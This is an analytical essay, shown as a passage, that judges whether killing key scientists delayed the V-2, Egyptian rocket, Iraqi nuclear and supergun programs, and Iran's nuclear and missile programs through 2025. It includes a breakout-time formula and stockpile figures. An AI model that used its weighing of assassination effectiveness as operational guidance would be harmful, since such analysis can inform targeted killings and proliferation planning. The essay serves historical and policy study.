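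Estimates of the delay differ as widely. Searby, who led the raid, put it at six months for the whole V-weapon program, which also included a flying bomb, but the published extract from his account gives no basis for that figure. Defense Media Network puts the delay to full production at about six weeks. The shorter estimate fits the physical damage better, since the bombs did little harm to the launch facilities and airfield, and work there resumed almost immediately. Defense Media Network also quotes two historians of the rocket team, Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, who considered the survival of the staff perhaps the raid's greatest failure.

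Whether the raid delayed the first launch by six weeks or six months matters because Germany was still making rockets when the war ended. According to *RAF Damages Nazi Rocket Site*, Germany launched over 3,000 V-2s between September 1944 and March 1945, or roughly 100 a week. At that rate, a six-week delay would have prevented about 600 launches, and a six-month delay about 2,600.

Both figures cover the whole raid, including wrecked buildings and the later decision to disperse production, so they don't isolate the effect of losing Thiel. Germany moved V-2 assembly into tunnels in central Germany, where concentration camp prisoners did much of the work. Conditions were so deadly that more people died making the rockets than died from their impact. Engineers also spent much of the following year trying to stop rockets from breaking up in flight.

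Weapons and Warfare calls Thiel the only irreplaceable loss and says engine development suffered without him. But the V-2 went to war with the type of engine his group had already developed. His death mainly hurt work on better engines, and by then the program was waiting mainly for reliable flights and a functioning factory. If he had died in 1940, when the engine was still unfinished, the program could have lost much more time.

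### Egypt's German engineers, 1962 to 1965

After 1945 several countries hired engineers from Peenemünde, and some later took jobs in Egypt. President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted long-range rockets that no supplier would sell him. Around 1960 his government recruited a group from a research institute in Stuttgart, including Wolfgang Pilz, who had worked on German rockets during the war and French ones after it. Pilz ran rocket development at a factory near Cairo. Paul Goercke worked on the rockets' electronics, and Hans Kleinwächter worked on guidance at his own laboratory in West Germany.

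In July 1962 Egypt launched four rockets and showed others in a parade, and Nasser announced that they could hit any target south of Beirut. The rockets flew, but the engineers had not built a working guidance system, so the rockets could hardly have hit a particular city, let alone a military base.

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had learned that Pilz was ordering parts for 900 rockets and set out to drive the Germans away. Heinz Krug, who managed a Munich company that bought supplies for the program, disappeared in September 1962. In November, attacks killed five Egyptian workers at the factory and badly injured Pilz's secretary. Kleinwächter survived an assassination attempt in February 1963. The following month, Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel who had threatened Goercke's daughter, and a court later convicted them. The arrests embarrassed the Israeli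 government, and the Mossad's director resigned.

This campaign removed a purchasing agent but no senior engineers. Most of the Germans were still working for Egypt after the Swiss arrests. They left mainly in 1964 and 1965, when West German employers offered them well-paid jobs at home, with encouragement from politicians in Bonn whom Israel had pressed to act. Pilz went home in 1965.

Most of the engineers who left did so a year or more after the worst of the violence, so it is unlikely that fear alone drove them out. Threats against their families probably made the offers of jobs at home more attractive, however. Much of the public record comes from the Swiss trial and from later accounts by Israeli officials, who had reason to credit their own service.

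The program had other troubles. In September 1962 Egypt sent troops into Yemen's civil war, where they stayed for five years at great expense while Egypt was short of the foreign currency it needed for imported parts and staff. In May 1965 it broke off diplomatic relations with West Germany over Bonn's recognition of Israel. Egypt could also turn to the Soviet Union, already its main arms supplier. The Soviets delivered Scud missiles in 1973, long after the German-designed rockets had ceased to matter.

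Nobody can estimate the delay in months, because Egypt never finished the guidance system and nobody knows how long the Germans would have taken to build one. Their departure removed nearly all the program's experience at once, since the Egyptians working with them had had only a few years to learn. But Egypt might have given up on the inaccurate and expensive rocket even if the Germans had stayed, particularly once it could get a better one from the Soviet Union.

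### El-Meshad, Osirak and Iraq's bomb

Iraq lost nuclear scientists both to attackers abroad and to its own police. It bought a reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s and in the mid-1970s asked France for another that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that France refused and instead agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association, the contract kept French personnel in charge of the reactor until 1989 and provided for international inspections and automatic cameras.

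Historians disagree on whether Iraq already had a weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that it did not. She described the country's pursuit of a weapons capability before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized," as quoted by the political scientist Jeffrey Fields in an article that FlaglerLive republished in 2025. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, by contrast, reports that the nuclear program made critical progress from 1979. Reiter repeats a report by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist, that Saddam Hussein directly ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. Other insiders accuse Hamza of exaggerating what he knew.

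In June 1980 an unidentified attacker in Paris killed Yahya El-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq. El-Meshad had come to France to test fuel for Iraq's reactor, according to Al Majalla's *The Long History of Suspicious Deaths of Egyptian Nuclear Scientists*. French officials suspected Israel. Al Majalla and Time's *Attack* describe him as the head of Iraq's nuclear program. Reiter calls him only a nuclear engineer and adds that Israeli agents may also have been behind the murders of two Iraqi engineers.

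El-Meshad's death did not noticeably delay the task that had brought him to France. Iraq received its first shipment of highly enriched uranium fuel in July 1980, a month after the killing. The reactor was still unfinished a year later, but many other factors could explain the delay.

In April 1979, saboteurs had damaged the reactor's core in a French factory, three days before it was due to leave for Iraq. Time reports that this delayed delivery by two years, but according to Fields the reactor was in Iraq by July 1980, which would limit the delay to about 15 months. Iraq went to war with Iran in September 1980. Iranian aircraft soon struck the nuclear center but, by the CIA's assessment, hit only secondary buildings. Iraq then kept international inspectors out for several months. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had operated.

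Iraq itself had imprisoned the most consequential scientist in this history, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Reiter describes him as the country's leading nuclear physicist. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, three months after the raid, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar eventually ran the program.

By Reiter's figures, the Iraqi program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Braut-Hegghammer similarly finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed, but she also finds that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Without a reactor to make plutonium, Iraq turned to enriching uranium.

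The raid may also have changed the scientists' minds. Imad Khadduri, who worked on the program, says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that he and his colleagues did not trust Saddam with a nuclear weapon until the bombing made them angry enough to work on one. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005) reports that Jafar's memoir also dates the quest for the bomb to the raid. Both men had an interest in presenting the weapons work as a response to aggression, and Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates his case. But if Khadduri is even partly right, an attack can add skilled people to a program by persuading those who had held back.

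Iraq had hired thousands of people, but they lacked the experience of a team that had done the work before, and the much larger program was still slow. Fields describes fitful progress until 1987, with scientific and organizational problems. A plan for a secret reactor, begun in 1985, never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq pursued several ways of enriching uranium, and by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more and plans for 1,000. Braut-Hegghammer calls the whole effort grossly inefficient but judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade after the raid.

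When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash program to make one or two weapons from uranium that was under international inspection. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) judges that it would have succeeded no earlier than 1991. The Gulf War ended both the crash program and the work on centrifuges. Jafar had expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, with enough material for one bomb by then. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995.

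Estimates of how long the 1981 raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program range from nothing to 15 years, the figure given by former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. A classified State Department assessment from the time, described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have done more harm than good.

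Much of this range comes from disagreement over what Osirak could have produced. Reiter collects estimates of its yearly plutonium output, which are 1 kilogram by the CIA, 2 by the Iraqis, 4 by the French and 8 by the Israelis. An advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so producing enough for a first bomb would have taken between about seven months and five years. A cruder design would have needed more plutonium. These figures also assume that nobody noticed the diversion. Getting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in front of French technicians, who could have had the fuel supply cut off.

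Jeremy Tamsett argued that the raid worked because it forced Iraq to switch to enrichment, and he cited Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as evidence. Reiter answers that Iraq had not yet solved several problems in designing the weapon itself, and would have faced them with plutonium too. If so, Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, and the loss of the reactor delayed a task that was not holding up the program. His argument is persuasive for the period before 1991 but applies less to later years, when Iraq might have finished the design work and the supply of material would have determined when it could build a bomb.

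None of these estimates isolates the effect of killing El-Meshad. Whatever he knew about the French reactor lost most of its value a year later, when Israel destroyed the reactor. Iraq then chose a route that required different skills and relied on a physicist it could release from prison.

### Gerald Bull and the supergun

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, had wanted since the 1960s to launch satellites from a giant gun. A project he led with Canadian and American funding fired a projectile to an altitude of about 180 kilometers in 1966, but lost that funding soon afterward. He then designed conventional artillery for several governments and was imprisoned in the United States for illegally exporting arms to South Africa. In 1988 Iraq hired his company, based in Brussels, to build what newspapers later called the supergun. Its barrel was to be about 150 meters long and a meter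 wide inside.

By early 1990 Bull's team had test-fired a smaller version of the supergun in Iraq, and European factories were making sections of the large barrel, which the buyers described as pipes for the petrochemical industry. Bull was also advising Iraq on artillery and missiles. Even if the supergun had worked, its military value was doubtful, because it could hardly have been moved or aimed at a new target and its size would have made it easy to find and bomb.

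An unidentified attacker killed Bull in Brussels on March 22, 1990. Many suspected Israel, but no one has stood trial. His company closed soon afterward. On April 11, British customs officers seized barrel sections awaiting shipment at Teesport, and authorities in other countries stopped more parts on their way to Iraq. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, the United Nations responded with a trade embargo, and the Gulf War began in January. Iraq never completed the large gun, and after the war inspectors oversaw the destruction of what remained.

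Bull's death and the seizures came so close together that either could have stopped the work. The seizures show that suppliers were still sending parts almost three weeks after he died, so his death did not immediately halt production. Iraq could not make the barrel sections itself, and after August it could not legally import replacements. The loss of parts is enough to explain why the gun remained unfinished in 1991.

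Bull's death alone may still have been enough to delay or stop the project. Very few people had ever designed guns of this kind, and he had spent nearly thirty years on them. If all the parts had arrived, Iraq would have had a barrel, some engineers who had worked with him and a small gun they had already fired. The engineers might have finished the large gun late or failed to make it work. Nobody can say how much delay his death caused, because Iraq never had the chance to try without him.

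Iraq's missile program did not depend on Bull in the same way. Its engineers had modified Soviet Scuds to fly farther, and in January 1991, ten months after his death, Iraq fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

### Why some programs stopped

| Program | Who held the scarce skill | Other setbacks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| German V-2 | A large German staff | Bomb damage, unreliable flights | Launches began in September 1944 |
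| Egyptian rockets | A small group of hired Germans | No guidance, shortage of money | Egypt abandoned them and obtained Soviet missiles |
| Iraqi bomb | Iraqi physicists, with French builders for the reactor | Sabotage, war with Iran, destroyed reactor | Iraq expanded the program in secret |
| Iraqi supergun | One foreign designer and his company | Seized parts, embargo, war | Iraq never finished it |

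The two programs that ended had both hired foreigners for skills they lacked. A foreign engineer can leave without abandoning his country, and he may have better prospects at home. Egypt could therefore lose engineers to well-paid job offers, which would have had much less effect on German engineers during the war or Iraqi physicists under Saddam. Foreign staff also leave behind a weaker group of trained successors if the host country has relied on them to do the work rather than teach it.

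Dependence on one designer is a separate weakness. Thiel and Bull were both unusually hard to replace, but Thiel's large organization had already turned his ideas into an engine that other people knew how to build. Bull's large gun existed only as plans and unassembled parts. Losing Bull would therefore have mattered much less to Iraq once the gun was firing, and losing Thiel would have mattered more to Germany before its engine worked.

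After losing Osirak, Iraq could still seek a bomb through uranium enrichment, and no one was going to sell it a finished one. Egypt, however, could obtain a different weapon that served much the same purpose as its own rocket, which made the rocket less worth rescuing. An outside supplier can therefore keep a program going by selling it parts or end it by selling the finished product.

Political will is harder to judge, because people tend to infer it from the outcome, crediting a government's determination when its program survives an attack and doubting it when the program ends. What governments spent and were willing to give up is better evidence. Saddam paid for a vastly larger nuclear program during a war with Iran, and put back in charge a physicist he had recently jailed as a suspected enemy. Nasser's government let its German engineers go while it was paying for a war in Yemen.

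In a policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that governments in the early stages of nuclear work are the most likely to give up after an attack, because rebuilding may seem too expensive. She adds that a country's security situation also shapes the result. Iraq was at an early stage when it was attacked in 1981 and did the opposite, so a program's stage does not reliably predict how its government will respond.

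Four programs are too few to show which of these factors matters most. Egypt's rockets and Iraq's gun both relied on foreigners, lacked essential parts or systems, and had Soviet missiles as a substitute, so any of the three could explain why they ended. The best test would be a program that loses several of its own scientists over many years while its government remains committed and keeps publishing some of the program's output or lets inspectors measure it. Iran's program between 2007 and 2020 comes closest.

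## Iran's nuclear and missile output during the killings of 2007 to 2020

Attackers in Tehran killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear program between January 2010 and January 2012. In November 2020 an attack outside the city killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had run the program's weapons work. *Overview* (2020), an updated version of Tobey's 2012 article, notes that Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain at various times for the earlier deaths, and that all three denied it. Throughout these years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly reported how much uranium Iran was enriching, so anyone can compare the program's output before and after each death.

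### Who died

Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, who died in January 2010, was a physics professor. Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer, died that November, the same day another attack wounded the physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. Darioush Rezaeinejad, who died in July 2011, was a postgraduate in electrical engineering. Only Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who died in January 2012, had a publicly identified job at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran called him a supervisor there, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site. In *Antinuclear Assassinations*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, James Kirchick calls him the plant's head of procurement.

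Counts of the dead differ. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six killings before June 2025, while RFE/RL's *The Black List* called Fakhrizadeh "at least the fifth" scientist to die since 2007. The doubtful case is Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist at the Isfahan plant, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. He died in January 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning, which may have been an industrial accident. The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* reports that two publications attributed his death to the Mossad, that the Iranian government and Mossad sources denied this, and that his sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Including him raises the total from five to six. Counts as high as ten also include missile officers, unexplained deaths or people who died alongside the target,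 such as Ahmadi Roshan's driver.

### Enrichment from 2007 to 2015

*Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015) compiles the IAEA's counts of centrifuges at Natanz. The table shows some of these counts alongside Iran's running total of low-enriched uranium, which contains about 3.5 percent uranium-235 and can fuel a power reactor. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride gas, about a third of which is fluorine.

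| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Total produced since 2007 | Nearest killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2009 | 3,936 | 1,010 kg | A year before Ali-Mohammadi's |
| January 2010 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg | Weeks after Ali-Mohammadi's |
| May 2010 | 3,936 | 2,427 kg | Six months before Shahriari's |
| Early November 2010 | 4,816 | 3,183 kg | Weeks before Shahriari's |
| May 2012 | 8,818 | about 6,200 kg | Four months after Ahmadi Roshan's |
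| May 2015 | 9,156 | 14,411 kg | Three years after Ahmadi Roshan's |

The 2010 totals come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) and its reports of May and November that year. The 2012 total comes from Business Recorder, and the last total comes from an Institute for Science and International Security (2015) analysis.

Iran's enrichment output was about 117 kilograms a month around the time of Ali-Mohammadi's death and about 230 four months after Ahmadi Roshan's. It then stayed near that level for several years in which no more nuclear scientists died in attacks. The doubling does not show that the killings sped up enrichment, or that they had no effect, since production might have grown faster without them.

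Ahmadi Roshan's case is the most informative, because his job directly affected the output that inspectors measured. A month after he died, Natanz had about 9,150 first-generation centrifuges, counting those not yet running. By August 2013, 18 months later, it had more than 15,400, an increase of two thirds, plus about 1,000 of a more advanced model. Iran may have bought some of the parts while he was alive, but if he did run procurement, a serious break in supply after his death should have shown up in these numbers.

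Iran also began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in February 2010, four weeks after Ali-Mohammadi's death. Iran told the IAEA that it wanted fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and it had been arguing with foreign governments about that fuel since 2009, so the timing alone does not show that the enrichment was retaliation.

### Sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy

The killings overlapped with Stuxnet, malware that made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond 2011) reports that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 machines and led Iran to switch off many more. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,772 at the end of January 2010. Most of this drop came before Ali-Mohammadi died, so his death cannot explain it.

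On November 16, 2010, inspectors found that no centrifuges at Natanz were enriching uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) raised Stuxnet as a possible cause but found the shutdown hard to evaluate. Most of the machines were running again within a week, and Shahriari died a week after that. If he had died in early November, the stoppage would have looked like a result of his death.

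Output per centrifuge also fell by about a fifth between early 2010 and the summer of 2011, a period that included two of the killings. Albright and Walrond suggested several causes, including aging machines, trouble in the newer groups of centrifuges, hidden damage from Stuxnet and poor manufacturing, but did not list the loss of scientists. They also reported that sanctions had left Iran short of a special steel and would sharply limit how many more first-generation centrifuges it could make. Iran still installed several thousand more over the next two years.

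Diplomacy had a much larger effect than any of these. How long a country needs to make fuel for a bomb depends on how many centrifuges it runs and how much each can do. Enrichment work has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU), and Lincy and Milhollin put the output of one Iranian centrifuge at 0.79 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb's worth of fuel takes about 4,000 SWU, so:

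time in years = 4,000 ÷ (number of centrifuges × 0.79)

With the 9,000 centrifuges it was running in 2015, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in just under seven months from natural uranium, or in less than two months from its stock of low-enriched uranium. The agreement it signed that year with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened this time to a year by limiting Iran to a small stock and 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz. An interim deal had already stopped enrichment above 5 percent, as the IAEA (2014) confirmed. The drop in output after 2015 therefore reflects a political decision, and so does much of the later rise. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaching its limits in mid-2019.

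### Why the production figures miss most of the victims' work

The time Iran needs to make fuel does not depend on how well it can design a weapon. Most of the scientists killed worked on weaponization or taught physics, and centrifuge counts don't measure either activity. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari, Abbasi-Davani and Fakhrizadeh were all leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's organized effort to build a bomb in the early 2000s. Their deaths could have badly damaged Iran's ability to make a weapon while enrichment at Natanz continued as before.

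But by 2010 Iran had no organized rush to build a weapon, so the killings could not interrupt one. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003 while "keeping open the option" of a bomb (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A halted program has no finishing date for a scientist's death to delay, but the loss can still lengthen the time the country would need to build a weapon once it decided to. If the killings raised that time from 12 months to 18, the IAEA's figures would look the same.

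The halt also gave Iran time to prepare for losses. In 2018 Israel took an archive from Tehran that included minutes of meetings in August and September 2003. The minutes describe a plan to divide the weapons work into a secret part and an open part that the scientists could explain as something else. Ali-Mohammadi urged his colleagues to record all their scientific work and keep their best staff. If they took his advice, they had more than six years to write down and teach what he knew before he died. Records would not have preserved all of it, since much of a weapons designer's skill is tacit. But the plan also placed related work in universities, where younger physicists could have learned part of that skill.

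### The missile program

Iran's missile program is a useful second test because Iran displays its missiles in parades, tests them in the open and has used them in war. On November 12, 2011, an explosion at a Revolutionary Guards base near Tehran killed General Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, who led the Guards' work on solid-fuel missiles, and at least 16 others. Crews can store solid-fuel missiles ready to launch, but they must fuel many liquid-fueled missiles first. Iranian officials said the explosion was an accident that occurred while soldiers were moving munitions. Some press reports, citing unnamed intelligence sources, attributed it to the Mossad. Either is plausible, since rocket propellant is dangerous to handle, and either way the program lost its leader and some of his colleagues at once.

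Iran's shorter-range solid-fuel missiles kept improving. Before the explosion, its Fateh-110 could fly about 300 kilometers. Iran unveiled a 500-kilometer version in 2015 and a 700-kilometer version, the Zolfaghar, in 2016. It fired the Zolfaghar at Islamic State targets in Syria in 2017. In 2020 it showed a solid-fuel missile with a claimed range of 1,400 kilometers.

Progress on the larger missiles is less clear. Iran tested the Sejjil, a two-stage solid-fuel missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometers, several times between 2008 and 2011. The next publicly known test flight was in January 2021. The loss of Moghaddam and his team may explain part of that gap, but Iran had other reasons not to test the Sejjil. It already had liquid-fueled missiles that could reach Israel, and it was putting much of its effort into accuracy. A 2010 UN resolution barred it from launching missiles that could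 carry a nuclear warhead, and testing one during the nuclear talks would have been awkward.

The explosion could therefore have delayed the Sejjil by nine years at most, and the actual delay was probably much shorter. As in the German rocket program after Walter Thiel's death, ambitious designs were more vulnerable to the loss of a key engineer than designs that many engineers already understood. Moghaddam's case also shows that visible output is limited evidence, because when a government puts off a missile for years, outsiders may not know whether it lacks the skill or the desire to build it.

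### Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh's death was more likely than anyone else's to set back the whole weapons effort, because he had led the Amad Plan and then the defense research organization that took over its staff, known by its Persian initials SPND.

In *We'll Go No More Enriching*, an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the defense analyst Dino Garner argues that earlier killings disrupted the program without crippling it, but that killing Fakhrizadeh removed its "central node." Garner says Fakhrizadeh understood how every component fit together, and that few others in the secretive organization did. The *Washington Post* reported at the time that his death would have little effect on Iran's current nuclear program. Both judgments can be true if "current" meant enrichment, which did not depend on him.

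Garner's argument about a central node is plausible for a program that keeps its teams apart, since someone has to know what each team needs from the others. But he does not estimate how much time Iran lost. SPND continued after Fakhrizadeh's death and had another head by the time of the 2026 strikes. Israel killed many more scientists in June 2025, so its planners evidently did not think his death had been enough. Even the Institute for Science and International Security, which considers the 2025 killings a severe blow, counts his death among the earlier losses that were "disruptive in the short term" but manageable in the long term.

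Iran's stock of enriched uranium was growing before Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed in November 2020, and it kept growing afterward. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) put the stock at 2,443 kilograms on November 2, 25 days before the killing, which was already 12 times the limit in the 2015 agreement. The stock had grown by 338 kilograms in the quarter before that date. It grew by 525 in the quarter that included his death and by 273 in the next, according to Janes, a defense intelligence company. An explosion that cut power at Natanz in April 2021 probably caused some of the slowdown.

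| Date | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | none |
| May 2021 | 3,241 kg | 2.4 kg |
| November 2021 | 2,490 kg | 17.7 kg |
| February 2025 | 8,294 kg | 274.8 kg |

These weights are for uranium alone. The November 2021 figures come from an AFP report on SpaceWar, and the 2025 figures come from an Institute for Science and International Security (2025) analysis. The total fell during 2021 while the most highly enriched part grew, partly because making higher grades uses up lower ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by June 13, 2025, Iran had 972 pounds (about 441 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, and enriching it from 60 to 90 percent takes little further work.

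Iran was already moving to expand enrichment before Fakhrizadeh was killed, so this growth was not simply a response to his death. Parliament passed its law on expanding enrichment within days of the killing, but lawmakers had taken up the bill beforehand. In November 2021 a spokesman for Iran's atomic agency credited that law with the agency's progress, according to Press TV's *Iran's stockpile of 60%-enriched uranium reaches 25 kilograms, AEOI spokesman says* (2021). His 25 kilograms roughly match the IAEA's 17.7 if he was giving the weight of the gas rather than of the uranium alone. More efficient centrifuges had also begun working at Natanz on November 14, 2020, when Fakhrizadeh was still alive, according to the IAEA report *Iran Feeds Advanced Centrifuges with Uranium* (2020).

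The law called for enrichment to 20 percent, not 60. Iran announced the higher level in April 2021, days after the explosion at Natanz, and inspectors verified it in May. The killing probably helped the law pass parliament and made it harder to oppose, but the explosion was a more immediate cause of the step to 60 percent.

The law also reduced what outsiders could see. In February 2021 Iran told the IAEA it would stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, along with other transparency measures. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement, and the IAEA (2025) says it lost continuous knowledge as a result. Figures on centrifuge production after that date are therefore weaker evidence than those from the years of the earlier killings.

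If anything, Fakhrizadeh's absence mattered more as Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew. In 2020 Iran would have needed months to produce fuel for a bomb, which left time to fill a gap in its weapons team. By 2025 the fuel was nearly ready, so a delay in weaponization would have delayed the bomb.

### The argument over killing scientists

Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, accepts that killings may delay a program but does not think they can stop one. He points out that a nuclear weapons program involves hundreds of key people, and finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb but too few to survive the loss of several. He suggests the US Army could very likely have replaced even General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project. Iran's production record supports him on enrichment, but it does not show whether he is right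 about the smaller group that knew how to design a weapon.

He also doubts that attackers can pick the right people, because they would have to know which problems the program will face next and who could solve them. His example is Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist of the Second World War. American scientists who had known Heisenberg feared that he would build Hitler a bomb. In December 1944 an American intelligence officer went to hear him lecture in Switzerland, with authority to act against him if the German project seemed close to success. It did not seem close, so the officer left him alone. Hans Bethe, who in 1942 had discussed a plan to kidnap Heisenberg, later said that by 1944 the idea "made no sense" because so little was happening in Germany.

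Defenders of the killings place more weight on fear. In an article first published in The Weekly Standard (2012), Kirchick argues that each death removes know-how and also warns other scientists away. He cites a report that the Mossad calls this second effect "white defection," meaning that frightened researchers move to purely civilian work. Tobey accepts that this could happen, but neither says how many Iranian scientists changed jobs. The best-known survivor, Abbasi-Davani, instead became head of Iran's atomic agency within months of the attack that wounded him. Before Israel killed him in June 2025, he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. But he had belonged to the Revolutionary Guards since his youth, and fear would more likely affect a student choosing a career.

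Tobey's strongest objection is that killings give a government a reason, or an excuse, to stop IAEA inspectors from learning who works on what and speaking to those people. In 2011 Abbasi-Davani told the agency's annual conference that the names of the dead had appeared in international sanctions documents, and demanded that it "clear its name." Tobey also warned of tighter secrecy, harder negotiations and retaliation. Iran's withdrawal from the Additional Protocol in 2021 is the sort of result he feared, although the sanctions dispute might have caused it anyway. Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four Ways the Killing of Iran's Nuclear Scientist*, similarly argued that Fakhrizadeh's death would undercut American security.

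Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, objected to the killings on wider grounds in 2015. CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*, a summary by their Stanford research center, gives their argument that threats to scientists are morally indefensible whoever makes them, including the Iranian government, which had imprisoned some of its own scientists. They also argued that the killings harm the free exchange of ideas and target experts whose cooperation with foreign colleagues could reduce nuclear dangers. The loss of such cooperation is difficult to measure, but it is real if a country's nuclear scientists come to see every foreign contact as a threat.

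The legal case against the killings is simpler, because scientists are civilians and the laws of war allow attacks on civilians only while they take a direct part in fighting. Tobey adds that a weapons scientist, unlike a terrorist, poses no immediate threat and is presumably obeying his own country's laws. He still expects a government that fears destruction to set such rules aside. Tamar Meisels's *Assassination* (2014) accepts that scientists are protected as civilians but argues that some who help make weapons for an unjust threat may be morally liable to attack. Applying that argument would require evidence of what each person was doing, and in Iran's case the evidence was often thin. Iranian state media linked Rezaeinejad's killing to the nuclear program, and the program's head later confirmed the link, but that does not show that Rezaeinejad was working on a weapon.

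Kirchick replies that the critics are comparing the killings with peace, when the real alternatives are sanctions, which hurt ordinary Iranians, and bombing, which could start a regional war. He considers a few deaths the more prudent choice. He also rejects any equivalence between American or Israeli scientists and those serving a government that threatens to destroy Israel. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Israel Aims To Make Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that Iran's leaders had counted on their large corps of experts to rebuild after any air strike, and that the killings were meant to take away that assurance. Kirchick sees the killings as making bombing less necessary, but the council's argument is that they make it more effective, which is closer to how Israel used the two together in June 2025.

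## Estimates of Iran's setback after the killings of 2025 and 2026

Iran had usually had months or years to replace each nuclear scientist it lost, but in June 2025 it lost many within days. Israel killed nine in the opening strikes of a twelve-day war and more before the ceasefire, while Israeli and American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants. The Israeli military (IDF, 2025) called the first nine "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons.

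### The scientists killed in June 2025

The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 people who died. Eleven were on a list that the IDF published, and the institute found the other eight in Iranian media. Nine of the eleven had worked on the Amad Plan, and all eleven had worked for or had ties to its successor, SPND. Six had been senior managers there. Their average age was 60.

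The other eight names are weaker evidence of damage to the weapons effort. The institute found no sign that any of them had worked for Amad or SPND. One was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, another was an antenna specialist, and a third was an AI researcher who may have been killed accidentally by an explosion in a neighboring building. Reporters for PBS's *Strike on Iran* said they could confirm only about five of the names they had. Eleven is a safer figure for the loss to weapons work than 19 or the 14 that Israel's ambassador to France gave.

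Even some of the eleven had moved away from technical work. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived the attack on him in 2010, had since run Iran's atomic agency, sat in parliament and stood for president. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi had been president of the nationwide Islamic Azad University since 2018. The institute thinks Azad helped SPND obtain foreign equipment and recruit graduates, so the program probably lost connections more than laboratory skill when Tehranchi died.

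Six of the eleven scientists killed were experts in explosives, four in the measurement of component tests, and at least three in computer simulation. Some had more than one specialty. The setback depends largely on how many experts in each field survived, which nobody outside Iran knows. The loss of six explosives experts would be a minor problem if Iran had 60 but could stop the work if it had only seven.

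Three of the eleven deaths look more serious. The three scientists taught nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that relied on unnamed government sources, described them as rare experts in calculating a weapon's yield. All three had also published with Majid Shahriari, who died in the attacks of 2010. After his death, at least these three colleagues still had part of his expertise, but the 2025 strikes killed them.

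### Destroyed records, threats and the second war

Israel also tried to make the killed scientists harder to replace. According to the institute, Israel destroyed a copy of Iran's nuclear weapons archive in the basement of the project's Tehran headquarters, along with development sites that probably held more data. If that was the only copy, the scientists' successors lost notes they would have learned from. But the institute does not say how many copies existed, and Amad's leaders had a policy of documenting their work.

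During the war, Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would be killed if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. The institute expects this to deter recruits, because anyone who joins a secret project must now worry about air strikes and colleagues who might inform on them.

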